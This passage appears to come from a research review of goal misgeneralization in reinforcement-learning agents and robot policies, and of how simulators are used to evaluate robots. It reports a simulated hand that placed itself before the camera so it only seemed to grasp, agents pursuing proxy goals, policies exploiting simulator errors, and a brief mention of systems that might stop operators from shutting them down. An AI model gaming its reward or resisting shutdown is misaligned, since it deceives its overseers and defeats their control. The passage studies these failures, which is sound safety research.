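$$\text{score} = w_{\text{cost}} \cdot \text{cost} + w_{\text{stops}} \cdot \text{stops} + w_{\text{night}} \cdot \text{night}$$

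It then searches for weights that reproduce the choices of its user, Alice. Her true weights are −1, −5 and −3, because she dislikes expense, stops and night flights. The weights 1, −5 and 2 describe someone who enjoys paying more and flying at night. Both sets explain the two choices the assistant has seen:

| Choice | Flight | Score with Alice's weights | Score with the wrong weights |
|---|---|---|---|
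| First | Cost 7, non-stop, night | −10 | 9 |
| First | Cost 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| First | Cost 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |
| Second | Cost 8, non-stop, night | −11 | 10 |
| Second | Cost 5, one stop, night | −13 | 2 |
| Second | Cost 7, one stop, day | −12 | 2 |

The non-stop flight ranks first each time. With the wrong weights, the assistant would later book the most expensive non-stop night flight it could find. One example of Alice taking the cheaper of two non-stop night flights would have ruled out those weights.

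Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn a proxy goal when the proxy is easier to learn than the intended goal, either because it depends on simpler features or because the agent meets it more often. They also give two conditions that are necessary for goal misgeneralization but don't guarantee it. First, training must be varied enough to produce a robust skill, since otherwise the policy memorizes sequences of actions and breaks in a new setting. Second, some proxy must correlate with the reward in training but not afterwards.

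### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin at the right end. The coin is the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million steps, then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

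The researchers also found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect them wherever the coins were. The fix is easy for someone who already knows that the coin's position needs to vary.

### Telling a wrong goal from a lack of skill

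An agent that misses a coin might just be bad at the game, so Langosco and colleagues counted dying or getting stuck, which is a failure of skill, separately from reaching the end of the level without the coin. Because an agent that ignores coins will run into some by accident, they also measured how often their agent would hit an invisible one. It missed visible coins slightly less often than invisible ones, so seeing the coin seems to have had a weak effect on its behavior. The agent that Shah and colleagues trained earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible.

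Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level passable to test whether the agent was heading for the wall or simply going right. The agent reached the wall in 114 trials and continued through it every time. The training algorithm uses a second network, the critic, to predict future reward and guide the policy's learning. The critic predicted the most reward just beside the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference to its predictions. The critic had thus learned a different proxy goal from the policy.

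Langosco and colleagues' formal test for goal-directed behavior compares two probabilities. For a path $\tau$, these are

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R) \qquad \text{and} \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The left-hand sum runs over possible goals $R$, and the right-hand sum over fixed rules $d$ that map what is directly in front of the agent to a move. The weights $\eta$ express how plausible each goal or rule is beforehand. If $p_{\text{agt}}$ is larger, pursuing some goal explains the path better than following a fixed rule.

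The researchers tried this on paths they constructed in a 20-by-20 grid. Some paths went straight from a random start to the square where the goal used to be, and the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that these were goal-directed. Other paths wandered at random unless they crossed a memorized route, and for these the probability was 0.07. The calculation soon becomes intractable in larger worlds, so for CoinRun the evidence comes from the invisible coin and the passable wall. The definition also doesn't specify how low the agent's reward must be to count as a failure.

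### Cheese, keys and chests

In another experiment, an agent learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When Langosco and colleagues moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. The agents kept relying on location until that region was quite large, even though the corner no longer predicted the cheese's position perfectly. So a little variation in training, which was enough in CoinRun, is not always enough.

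The third game rewards the agent for opening chests, each of which uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. In the test the ratio was reversed. The agent still went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying.

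### Following a misleading partner

Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization covers any learning system, not only those trained with reinforcement learning. It is also stricter than Langosco and colleagues' definition because it requires the system to remain capable of the intended task.

The main example is an agent that other researchers had built for a different purpose. It must visit colored spheres in a simulated three-dimensional landscape, in an order that changes each episode. During training, an expert bot sometimes visited the spheres in the correct order and then disappeared at random. The agent learned to follow the bot and remember the order.

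In the test, the bot always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it skillfully around the obstacles, was penalized repeatedly, and scored far worse than a policy that moved at random. The agent's observations included its own past rewards, so it had the information it needed to detect the mistake. The researchers had never rewarded it for following the bot, but they had also trained it to predict where the bot was, which may have made following easier to learn. When they turned its camera image upside down, the same agent got stuck, which is a capability failure.

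An agent's own success can also create the situation that distinguishes the wrong goal from the intended one. In one of Shah and colleagues' grid worlds, an agent gains reward from apples and loses reward to monsters, and a shield destroys any monster that runs into it. One agent was trained in 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. Agents trained in 100-step episodes did not do this.

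### A thousand agents and a yellow line

Langosco and colleagues trained another maze agent to reach a yellow diagonal line. When the maze instead contained a yellow gem and a red line, the agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. It seemed to have learned to pursue color rather than shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that the agent saw a shrunken image in which lines vanished about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time. This could account for some of the preference. They built a smaller maze with pure colors and shapes that stayed visible. The smaller maze also cut a training run from 40 hours of GPU time to 40 minutes, so they could train over 1,000 agents and test them in more than 10 million episodes.

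The first 100 agents differed only in the *random seed*, the number that sets a network's initial weights and, here, the order of mazes it trains on. Most of the agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line. When the line was green, many preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. Most were still as good at solving mazes as before. A trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for random movement.

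The explanation lies in how the network receives an image, as three grids of numbers for red, green and blue. Yellow shows up in both the red and the green grid, so an agent can find a yellow line using either. On a black background, an agent that relies on the green grid cannot see a red line at all. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek offered agents a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly between preferring red and preferring green. This preference accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly they favored the yellow gem over a red line, so much of what had looked like a preference for yellow was an arbitrary choice of color channel.

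The researchers then trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three grids. Exactly one agent, though highly capable, strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A developer who trained a hundred such agents would probably not have seen this behavior.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained maze agents to reach objects that varied in color and shape. They found that shape usually mattered more, so there is no general rule that agents favor color. When they trained an agent on one object and then on another, it often kept some of its attraction to features of the first. If this holds for robots, a policy's goal could depend on earlier stages of training that its current developers did not run.

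### Why robots are exposed

A simulator's builder decides which features vary independently and which always occur together. CoinRun's designers wanted varied levels so they could test whether agents generalize. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which describes the version Langosco and colleagues used, reports that the level generator varied the platforms, crates and obstacles but kept the coin at the far right.

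Robot simulators contain similar pairings. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026) notes that the standard simulated tests for VLAs typically keep each object within a fixed or narrow region. A policy can then pick up the right object by going to where that object usually is, without using its name in the instruction.

On this view, domain randomization can help create the problem. Varying friction, mass and lighting produces the robust skill that goal misgeneralization requires, but the tray stays at the left end of the counter throughout training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that agents trained with domain randomization pursued proxy goals in grid worlds.

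The builder could also randomize the tray, but something else would stay fixed. Shah and colleagues point out that every training set has many features that never change, and that nobody can anticipate all the ones that will matter. Similarly, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, consider it infeasible to list every household safety rule, such as not leaving a blanket on a space heater or not handing a whole blueberry to a one-year-old.

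### Why a skilled robot could do more harm

Langosco and colleagues argue that incompetence causes only accidents, whereas a competent agent with the wrong goal can use its skill to reach arbitrarily bad situations. The agent with the misleading partner is a small-scale example. It would usually have scored 0 or 1 by standing still or moving at random, but it got a large negative score by skilfully following the bot.

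Suppose a kitchen has a lit burner at the left end of the counter. An arm with a weak grip might drop a plastic cup on the way there, but the skilled arm would steer around the kettle and set the cup on the flame every time.

However, a clumsy robot can also cause harm without pursuing any goal, as when a humanoid injures someone by falling over. The argument is more convincing about how bad the worst outcomes become as skill increases than about which failure does more damage today. Langosco and colleagues had much more advanced systems in mind, including ones that might stop their operators from shutting them down, but their experiments do not test for such behavior.

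### Objections and replies

One objection is that most of this evidence comes from small game worlds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still explains goal misgeneralization with the coin experiment, which suggests that nothing clearer has replaced it. Defenders reply that the argument doesn't depend on the size of the world or the network. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of sums with two unknowns, each of which required a request for the missing values. Gopher then output the question "What's 6?" when given 6 + 2, a sum with no unknowns.

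*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent example that is more dramatic but also more artificial. The researchers taught a small language model to respond under two names. As Alice it answered questions labeled A and refused those labeled B, and as Bob it did the reverse. They then rewarded correct answers to A questions only. Accuracy on these rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on the same questions labeled B fell from 40% to zero, because the model now always responded as Alice. It could still answer the questions but no longer did so under label B. The researchers had deliberately made this failure possible, and they do not expect natural failures to look much like it. Neither language model controls a body, so these results do not show whether embodied agents have behaved in this way.

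Critics also dispute the inference that training may find the wrong goal because many goals fit the training data. The essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, which is mainly about AI systems that might deceive their developers, points out that a similar argument would predict that neural networks never generalize. In its example, a network trained on 992 addition problems generalized, even though almost every function that fits those problems gives wrong answers to others. The CoinRun results support the critics, because agents trained on levels with 2% of coins moved learned to collect coins, although countless strange goals would also have fit those levels. The objection doesn't defeat the four-step argument, which relies on the learner's biases rather than the number of possible goals. That argument establishes that a wrong goal is possible, but only experiments can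 show how likely one is.

The same essay argues that "goal" is just a label people put on a bundle of learned habits. Brown and Young's results suggest that the label can still be useful. They tested 108 agents on pairs of objects, most of which the agents had never seen together, and gave each object a score for each agent such that

$$P(\text{agent reaches } A \text{ before } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{score}_A - \text{score}_B)}}$$

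Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted which option was chosen more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. There is no reason to expect unrelated reflexes to produce such consistent choices.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined one of Langosco and colleagues' cheese-seeking agents and found eleven groups of internal values that tracked the cheese's position. Changing one of the 32,768 values at that stage of the network often sent the agent to a different part of the maze, so its behavior was more than a reflex to turn right. But the agent did not have one simple wrong goal either. In about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the old corner, it reached the cheese roughly 71% of the time, and more often when the cheese was nearby. Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023), in *Goal Misgeneralization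 as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, likewise found that agents generally pursued a mixture of goals, often for no reason the researchers could identify. A robot might therefore pursue the intended goal in most kitchens and a proxy in a few.

The remaining objection is that the experimenters created the correlations themselves. Langosco and colleagues did fix the cheese in the corner and choose the ratio of keys to chests. But they did not create the correlation in CoinRun, because the coin was already at the far right of every level in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced the game. The agent that followed its partner was not designed to fail either. In each case, though, the researchers knew which feature to change in the test.

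Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to fail, so the examples are weak evidence of how common the problem is. They suggest measuring this by changing the features that stayed fixed in training and counting what fraction of the changes expose a wrong goal. For the kitchen arm, this would mean moving the tray, the window and the stove one at a time. The test would still miss any fixed feature that nobody thought to list.

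## Two views of simulation as a test of a robot

The test that Shah and colleagues suggest takes little effort in a simulator, where a developer can change the kitchen by editing a file and run the arm a thousand times overnight. The same test in physical kitchens would take people weeks. Robotics researchers disagree about how far they can rely on the simulated test. Some think a good simulator can replace the physical robot in testing. Others use simulation to discard weak policies and then evaluate the rest in physical trials.

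### A simulator in place of the robot

The most obvious argument for simulated tests is that they cost less. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), from the Toyota Research Institute, says that getting meaningful statistics from physical tests alone is "prohibitively expensive and time consuming". The institute's researchers ran 1,800 physical trials and over 47,000 simulated ones. A person had to watch each physical trial and answer a list of questions about it, while a program scored the simulated trials by checking where the objects ended up.

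Simulated tests are also easy to repeat. The institute's evaluators lined up objects by hand with an overlaid image of the intended scene to give two policies the same start on a physical table, whereas a simulator can restore a scene from one stored number. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When the World Is the Test Suite*, compare this with ordinary software, whose developers can rerun automatic tests after every edit. They think a simulator can stand in for the robot in the same way, but add that developers rarely measure whether each simulated pass carries over to the hardware.

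Some newer simulators are neural networks that predict the next camera image after each action. *RoboWorld* (2026) used one to replay trials from RoboArena, a large physical benchmark, with eight policies that chose their actions from the generated images. The test took 100 hours of GPU time, and its ranking of the policies closely matched the physical one. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports that policies scored slightly higher in its simulator than on the robot. It argues that the simulator is still useful because a policy that does substantially better there will probably do better on the robot too.

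A simulator can also stage situations that nobody would want to arrange with a physical robot, such as a lit burner where the arm tends to put plastic cups. In *No Free Checker*, a survey of about 150 ways to judge robot behavior, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) describe VeoEval, a system that runs policies inside a video-generating model. Its tests include ordinary scenes, unfamiliar ones and scenes meant to provoke failures, and a person scores each generated video. Wan and colleagues also warn that such videos may show a task succeeding where the robot would have failed.

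### Physical trials as the standard

Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, call simulated environments an imperfect replica of the real world and note that even carefully matched ones sometimes give inaccurate evaluations of a policy. They organized physical tests at seven universities that own the same model of robot arm. A central server picks two policies at random. An evaluator, who does not know which policies they are, arranges a scene, writes an instruction, and runs both policies from the same starting position. The evaluator gives each a progress score from 0 to 100, chooses the better one, and explains the choice.

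The evaluators made 612 such comparisons among seven policies. To check the ranking, Atreya and colleagues had them also run the other five policies on each task, making 4,284 runs in total. The ranking from pairs was closer to the ranking from all the runs than the ranking from a conventional test was. The conventional test used a fixed set of 17 tasks and 44 runs per policy. This comparison somewhat favors RoboArena, because the full ranking used the same tasks as the pairs and the conventional test used different ones.

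RoboArena's evaluators choose their own scenes, so it is hard to vary one condition at a time, for example to find out whether moving the tray changes what the arm does. Before a new policy enters the pool, a trained evaluator also has to try it out, ready to intervene. This protects the hardware, but it would also keep the most dangerous policies out of the benchmark.

Physical testing also suffers from small samples. If two policies both succeed half the time and each gets 25 trials, the difference between their measured success rates has a standard error of 14 percentage points, so one could easily look much better by luck. The Toyota researchers warn that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise because their samples are too small.

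### Policies tuned to a simulator's score

A simulator that predicts well how today's policies perform on a real robot may stop doing so once developers optimize for its score. *X2Real* (2026) warns that a high score may reflect only how well a policy exploits the simulator. Trying a hundred versions of a policy and keeping the top scorer selects for the same simulator errors that reinforcement learning exploits.

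*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes fine-tuning copies of a learned simulator for a four-legged robot. Every copy predicted motion better than the original, both one step and eight steps ahead, but most produced worse policies. The researchers do not know why. They observed that the failed policies had moved 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the simulator's training data than a policy that worked, into situations where nobody had measured the simulator's accuracy. They also found that simulators trained on a recording with no falls almost never predicted a fall.

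*Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) reports that several training methods did well in simulation but transferred unreliably. The policies that transferred best often scored lower in simulation than on the robot, because the simulated worlds varied widely. A developer therefore cannot predict real performance by subtracting a standard amount from every simulated score.

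Cui, Rayyan and colleagues (2026), in *Contact-Anchored Policies*, also warn that even minor differences between simulation and reality can make it hard to turn rising scores in simulation into better performance on a physical robot. They still use a simulator, but one that gives up realism for speed and variety, with 915 objects to pick up, which makes it harder for a policy to overfit.

The researchers used simulation mainly to find out how each version of a policy failed. One version often grasped objects without lifting them far enough, which they traced to demonstrations in which the gripper barely moved after the grasp. They removed the motionless frames and trained again. An evaluator who had not seen the simulated results then tested four versions on the robot, and the physical results broadly agreed with the simulated ones.

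### Correcting the simulator with paired trials

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, combine the two kinds of test in a method called SureSim. Simulation supplies most of the trials, and a few physical trials measure the simulator's error. The procedure is as follows:

1. Draw many environments at random from the distribution in which the robot will work.
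2. Build a simulated copy of each and run the policy in it.
3. Pick a few of these environments at random and run the policy there on the physical robot too. These are the paired trials.
4. Average the simulated scores, then add the average difference between the physical and simulated scores in the paired trials.

With $n$ paired environments and $N$ additional simulated ones, the estimate of the robot's average physical score is

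$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} F_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(Y_i - F_i\right)$$

where $Y_i$ is the physical score in environment $i$ and $F_i$ is the simulated score in its copy. (SureSim's main version also includes the paired environments in the first average, which makes little difference when $N$ is large.) Simulated scores enter once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so any systematic error in the simulator cancels on average. Badithela and colleagues also compute a confidence interval that is valid for any number of trials, provided the scores have known upper and lower limits.

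Suppose the kitchen arm succeeds in 1,600 of 2,000 simulated kitchens, a success rate of 0.80. The company also runs it in 50 physical kitchens and their simulated copies. It succeeds in 41 of the copies but only 34 of the physical kitchens, so the average difference is −0.14. The corrected estimate is 0.80 − 0.14 = 0.66. The physical trials alone would have given 0.68. The corrected estimate is slightly lower because the 50 kitchens were a little easier than usual, at least in simulation, where the arm succeeded in 82% of them.

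These totals do not reveal whether the simulator helped. That depends on whether the arm failed in the same kitchens both times. The table shows two invented ways to reach the same totals:

| | Failures mostly match | Failures unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds in both | 33 | 28 |
| Succeeds only in simulation | 8 | 13 |
| Succeeds only on the robot | 1 | 6 |
| Fails in both | 8 | 3 |
| Correlation between outcomes | 0.57 | 0.01 |
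| Standard error, physical trials alone | 6.6 points | 6.6 points |
| Standard error, corrected estimate | 5.7 points | 8.5 points |

In the first case, the simulator makes the estimate more precise, and the company would need about 66 physical trials to match that precision without it. In the second, the estimate is still right on average, but it would have been more precise if the company had ignored the simulator.

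### What the correction assumes

The most important assumption is that the test environments come from the distribution of interest. If the company's 50 physical kitchens and 2,000 simulated ones all have the tray on the left, the estimate will apply only to such kitchens, however many trials the company runs. Yet a simulator with crude physics could probably expose the arm's proxy goal if someone moved the tray, because the arm would head for the wrong end there too.

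The paired and additional environments must also come from the same distribution, or the simulated scores will not cancel. Badithela and colleagues could only approximately meet this condition. They used about 120 physical objects, most of them toy kitchen items, as a stand-in for the real distribution. They took the additional simulated objects from existing online collections and left out kinds that had no physical counterpart.

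In one experiment, simulated scores averaged 0.820 on copies of the physical objects and 0.772 on additional objects. The correction lowers the estimated physical score by about 5 points, from 0.825 to 0.777. The lower estimate is better if the additional objects represent the robot's future work more closely than the 120 physical ones do, but it is too low if they are just harder.

The method also estimates only an average, which reveals little about rare accidents.

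### When simulated trials add information

Let $\sigma_Y^2$ and $\sigma_F^2$ be the variances of the physical and simulated scores from one environment to another, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between them. The average of $n$ physical scores has a variance of $\sigma_Y^2/n$. The variance of the corrected estimate is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{\mu}) = \frac{\sigma_F^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_Y^2 + \sigma_F^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_Y\sigma_F}{n}$$

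The first term becomes negligible when there are many simulated runs. The corrected estimate is then more precise than physical trials alone only if $\sigma_F^2 < 2\rho\,\sigma_Y\sigma_F$, which means

$$\rho > \frac{\sigma_F}{2\sigma_Y}$$

If the simulated and physical scores have equal variance, their correlation must be above one half for subtracting the simulated scores to remove more noise than it adds. The threshold is about 0.41 for the kitchen arm, because its simulated scores vary less than its physical ones. A simulator that overstated every score by the same amount would work perfectly, because the correlation would be 1.

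Developers can avoid the threshold by giving the simulator less weight. *Sim2Val* (2025), which tested self-driving and four-legged robots, uses a technique called control variates. It multiplies the simulated scores in both parts of the formula by a number $\lambda$. With many simulated runs and the best choice of $\lambda$, the variance falls to $(1-\rho^2)\,\sigma_Y^2/n$, so any correlation other than zero helps. With a correlation of one half, developers would need a quarter fewer physical trials for the same precision.

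But the developer has to estimate the best $\lambda$ and the remaining variance from the same few paired trials. Badithela and colleagues object that the resulting confidence intervals have no guarantee for small samples. When they tested the technique with one simulator standing in for reality and increased the number of simulated runs, the intervals could miss the true average more often than they should.

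### Agreement across environments and across policies

The correlation in these formulas is calculated across environments for a single policy. Studies of simulators often report a different correlation, calculated across the average scores of several policies. Suppose three policies succeed in 60%, 75% and 90% of simulated kitchens, and in 40%, 55% and 70% of physical ones. The correlation across policies is perfect, so a developer could safely use the simulator to choose the best policy. But these figures do not show whether any of the policies fails in the same kitchens in simulation and in reality. If the failures are unrelated, the simulator does not help SureSim.

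*SO-101 Bench* (2026), a benchmark for a small robot arm, illustrates the difference. Every policy succeeded more often in simulation than on the robot, by 9 to 31 percentage points. Simulated and real outcomes agreed in 56 to 91% of paired trials, depending on the policy, but comparisons between policies in simulation also held on the robot. Outcomes can agree often even when they are barely correlated. In the invented table's second column, they agree in 62% of kitchens with almost no correlation, because the arm usually succeeds in both settings.

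### What SureSim saved

Badithela and colleagues tested two policies on a physical arm. The first was a *diffusion policy*, which produces actions by gradually refining random noise. They trained it on 200 demonstrations of putting a tomato on a plate and tested it on other objects. The second was π0, a VLA that they fine-tuned to put each of seven objects in a box, using 40 demonstrations per object. Scores ran from 0 for no grasp to 1 for complete success, with partial credit in between.

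The researchers took two steps to make the outcomes of paired simulated and physical runs more alike. Diffusion policies act partly at random, so both runs in a pair used the same random seed. The researchers also replaced each simulated score with the average from 20 starting positions within a 2-centimeter square, since a tiny shift in an object's position can decide whether a grasp succeeds. Single success-or-failure results from simulation and the physical robot would probably have correlated weakly.

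Each test used 60 paired trials, and the researchers repeated the analysis on 100 random selections of the data. The table gives averages over these selections:

| Policy | Mean physical score | Correlation | Variance of physical scores | Variance of the differences | Physical trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 0.246 | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.825 | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
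| π0, three starting positions | 0.983 | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

For the diffusion policy, 700 additional simulations narrowed the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16. The variances alone suggest that the simulator could have saved nearly half the physical trials. The actual saving was smaller, presumably because the intervals have to remain valid for small samples.

In the last row, the variance of the differences is twice that of the physical scores, so the simulator could only add noise. The researchers used the same robot, policy and simulator as in the row above, but left out the most difficult starting position. Without it, π0 almost always succeeded, and the simulator could not predict the few remaining imperfect scores. This is discouraging for safety testing, because developers will mostly want to certify policies that rarely fail.

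More simulation would not have helped much in the other two cases either. The interval for π0 with four starting positions stopped shrinking after about 500 additional simulations, because only 60 paired trials measured the simulator's error.

### Later methods

*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the same estimator to fine manipulation. It builds the simulated scenes with 3D Gaussian splatting, which reconstructs a scene from photographs. This could make paired trials easier to set up, but the physical trial in each pair still takes as long as before.

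In *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026) argue that methods like SureSim depend too heavily on a faithful simulator. Their algorithm uses simulated results to bet on whether the next physical score will be above or below the current estimate. The final estimate is an average of the physical scores, weighted by the size of each bet. They prove that this weighted average is more accurate than a plain average only when the reduction in variance outweighs the bias that the weights introduce.

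They also argue that a simulator can be "wrong but informative". This also holds, up to a point, for SureSim, which tolerates a large error if the error is about the same everywhere.

Developers often want to rank several policies rather than score one. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) uses simulation to help decide which policies to run on the robot next. The method sets a limit on the risk of any mistake in the ranking and divides that risk among the pairs of policies. Pairs that look easy to separate in simulation get a larger share, so they need fewer physical trials. Once the trials settle a pair, its share goes to the harder pairs. Misleading simulation results can waste trials but cannot raise the risk of a wrong ranking above the chosen limit.

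In tests on data from RoboArena and the Toyota study, AnyRank needed up to 50% fewer physical trials than other methods with comparable guarantees. The same paper criticizes RoboArena's way of turning preferences into a ranking because it has no such guarantee and can often be wrong when there are few comparisons.

Developers can also run fewer physical trials without using a simulator. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the most informative physical test next, within a limit of 100 trials. The researchers varied the camera's viewpoint, the height of the table and the position of the object.

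## Have embodied agents pursued proxy goals?

A robot that does the wrong thing may only be clumsy, or it may be doing what its training rewarded. Three tests, adapted from Shah and colleagues' definition, pick out the cases in which an agent pursued a proxy goal:

1. Did the agent stay competent? It should still grasp, steer or walk about as well as it did in training.
2. Did its behavior serve one identifiable other end? An observer should be able to say what the agent was achieving instead.
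3. Was the training signal correct? The reward, or the demonstrator, should have been right in every training situation.

The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin passes all three tests, but it is a video game character. For robots, it also matters whether a case occurred in a simulator or on hardware, because a simulated case doesn't show whether both the skill and the wrong goal would transfer to a physical robot.

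### When the training signal was wrong

One well-known case doesn't count as goal misgeneralization because the training signal itself was flawed. In their research for *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots without a written reward function. People compared short video clips of the robot's behavior, and a second network learned to predict their choices and supplied the reward. A simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

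The hand stayed skilful and its behavior had a clear goal, but the reward was wrong because people had approved of the clips. This is reward misspecification, as with the kitchen arm that held its mug above the tray and never let go. The researchers added lines to the scene that made depth easier to judge. Faulty simulator physics can also reward bad behavior, as with navigation agents that slid along simulated walls.

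### Driving by the wrong cue

A policy can learn to take the right action for the wrong reason even when every action in its demonstrations is correct.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of a car whose camera sees both the road and the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the human driver brakes, so a policy can reproduce the recorded braking by watching the light and ignoring pedestrians. When the policy drives alone, the light comes on only after it has braked, so nothing prompts it to brake. The paper reports the same effect in simulated control tasks and Atari games, where policies performed worse when they could also see the demonstrator's previous action.

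In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, Santana and colleagues (2019) found the problem in a driving simulator without having deliberately introduced it. A car waiting at a red light is usually still waiting a moment later, so low speed is correlated with not accelerating in the recordings. Their policies learned this correlation, stopped too often and had trouble starting again.

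Both cases are shortcuts that lead to incompetence, and neither is a convincing example of a proxy goal. A car that sits at a green light is not pursuing some other goal, and a fixed rule connecting speed to the accelerator explains its behavior as well as a goal would.

### The spoon and the Coke can

VLAs' failures can be more revealing, because these models have learned many tasks and receive an instruction naming one of them. If the robot carries out a different task, an observer can identify which one.

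*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a pool of over a million recorded robot episodes from many separate projects. When told to put a spoon on a towel in a simulator, all three consistently went for a Coke can. Both tasks occur in the training data, but the spoon appears in one project's recordings and the Coke can appears only in another's. The policies had apparently learned which task goes with which kind of picture.

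Xing and colleagues then produced the failure on a physical arm. They recorded 20 demonstrations of putting a tissue bag on a plate, all filmed from the left, and 20 of putting a snack bag on the plate, all filmed from the right. Both bags were on the table every time. They fine-tuned the VLA π0 on these recordings and then swapped the camera positions. When the instruction named the snack bag but the camera was on the left, the arm often took the tissue bag.

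To measure this, human evaluators watched a video of each trial and scored it 1 if the arm clearly went for the other object, 0.5 if its behavior was ambiguous, and 0 if it tried to follow the instruction, whether or not it succeeded. The average score is called the *shortcut degree*.

| Training data | Shortcut degree | Success with cameras swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 0.6 | 0.2 |
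| With a third object, seen from both cameras | 0 | 0.75 |
| With artificial images from the other camera's position | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The second row suggests that the first policy already had the necessary motor skill and lacked only the right rule for choosing an object. The added demonstrations never showed the original objects from their other cameras, yet the arm then handled the swapped pairings correctly in three quarters of trials. This roughly meets Shah and colleagues' condition that a little more tuning should be enough for the policy to do the intended task.

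A score of 1 requires only an attempt at the other object, so the shortcut degree does not measure how often the arm finished the wrong task.

### When more viewpoints made things worse

Xing and colleagues varied the training data more finely in LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks for a robot arm. They built two sets of demonstrations, each with its own range of camera angles and its own object positions, then tested policies with the pairings swapped. Widening the range of angles within each set, or bringing the two ranges closer together, took all three policies they tried from complete reliance on the shortcut to some success, though the policies stopped doing the wrong task before they learned the correct one.

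But extra variety could also do harm. When the researchers raised the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 and gave each task its own viewpoint, a small VLA's success on new pairings dropped to zero. Each viewpoint now identified a single task, so the policy had even less need for the instruction.

The researchers explain this with a measure of how much an irrelevant factor $v$, such as the camera angle, reveals about a relevant one $u$, such as which object to pick up:

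$$\bar{I}(u,v) = \frac{2\,I(u,v)}{H(u) + H(v)}$$

$H(u)$, the entropy of $u$, measures in bits how hard $u$ is to guess. $I(u,v)$ is the number of bits that knowing one factor reveals about the other. The measure is 0 if the factors are independent and 1 if each determines the other.

Suppose that two equally large collections share no objects and no camera angles, and that within each collection the two factors vary independently. The camera angle then reveals which collection a picture came from and nothing more, so $I(u,v)$ is exactly one bit. The measure works out as

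$$\bar{I}(u,v) = \frac{4}{C + 4}$$

where $C$ adds up the entropies of objects and angles inside the two collections. With one object and one angle in each, $C$ is 0 and the measure is 1. With four equally common objects and four equally common angles in each, $C$ is 8 and the measure falls to a third. The angle still gives away the collection, but that now narrows the choice only to four objects.

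Open X-Embodiment is close to the bad case. Only 165 of its 182,158 tasks occur in more than one of its component collections, and most of the collections contain fewer than ten tasks.

Xing and colleagues also derive an upper limit for overlapping collections, which falls to zero when they share every object and every angle. However, their proof tacitly assumes that the shared items are equally common in both. If one collection shows mugs 99% of the time and uses the left camera 99% of the time, while the other shows bowls and uses the right camera just as often, the two still share every object and angle. The formula therefore gives zero, but the true value is about 0.86. A few unusual recordings may thus leave a shortcut almost intact.

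### Soup instead of butter

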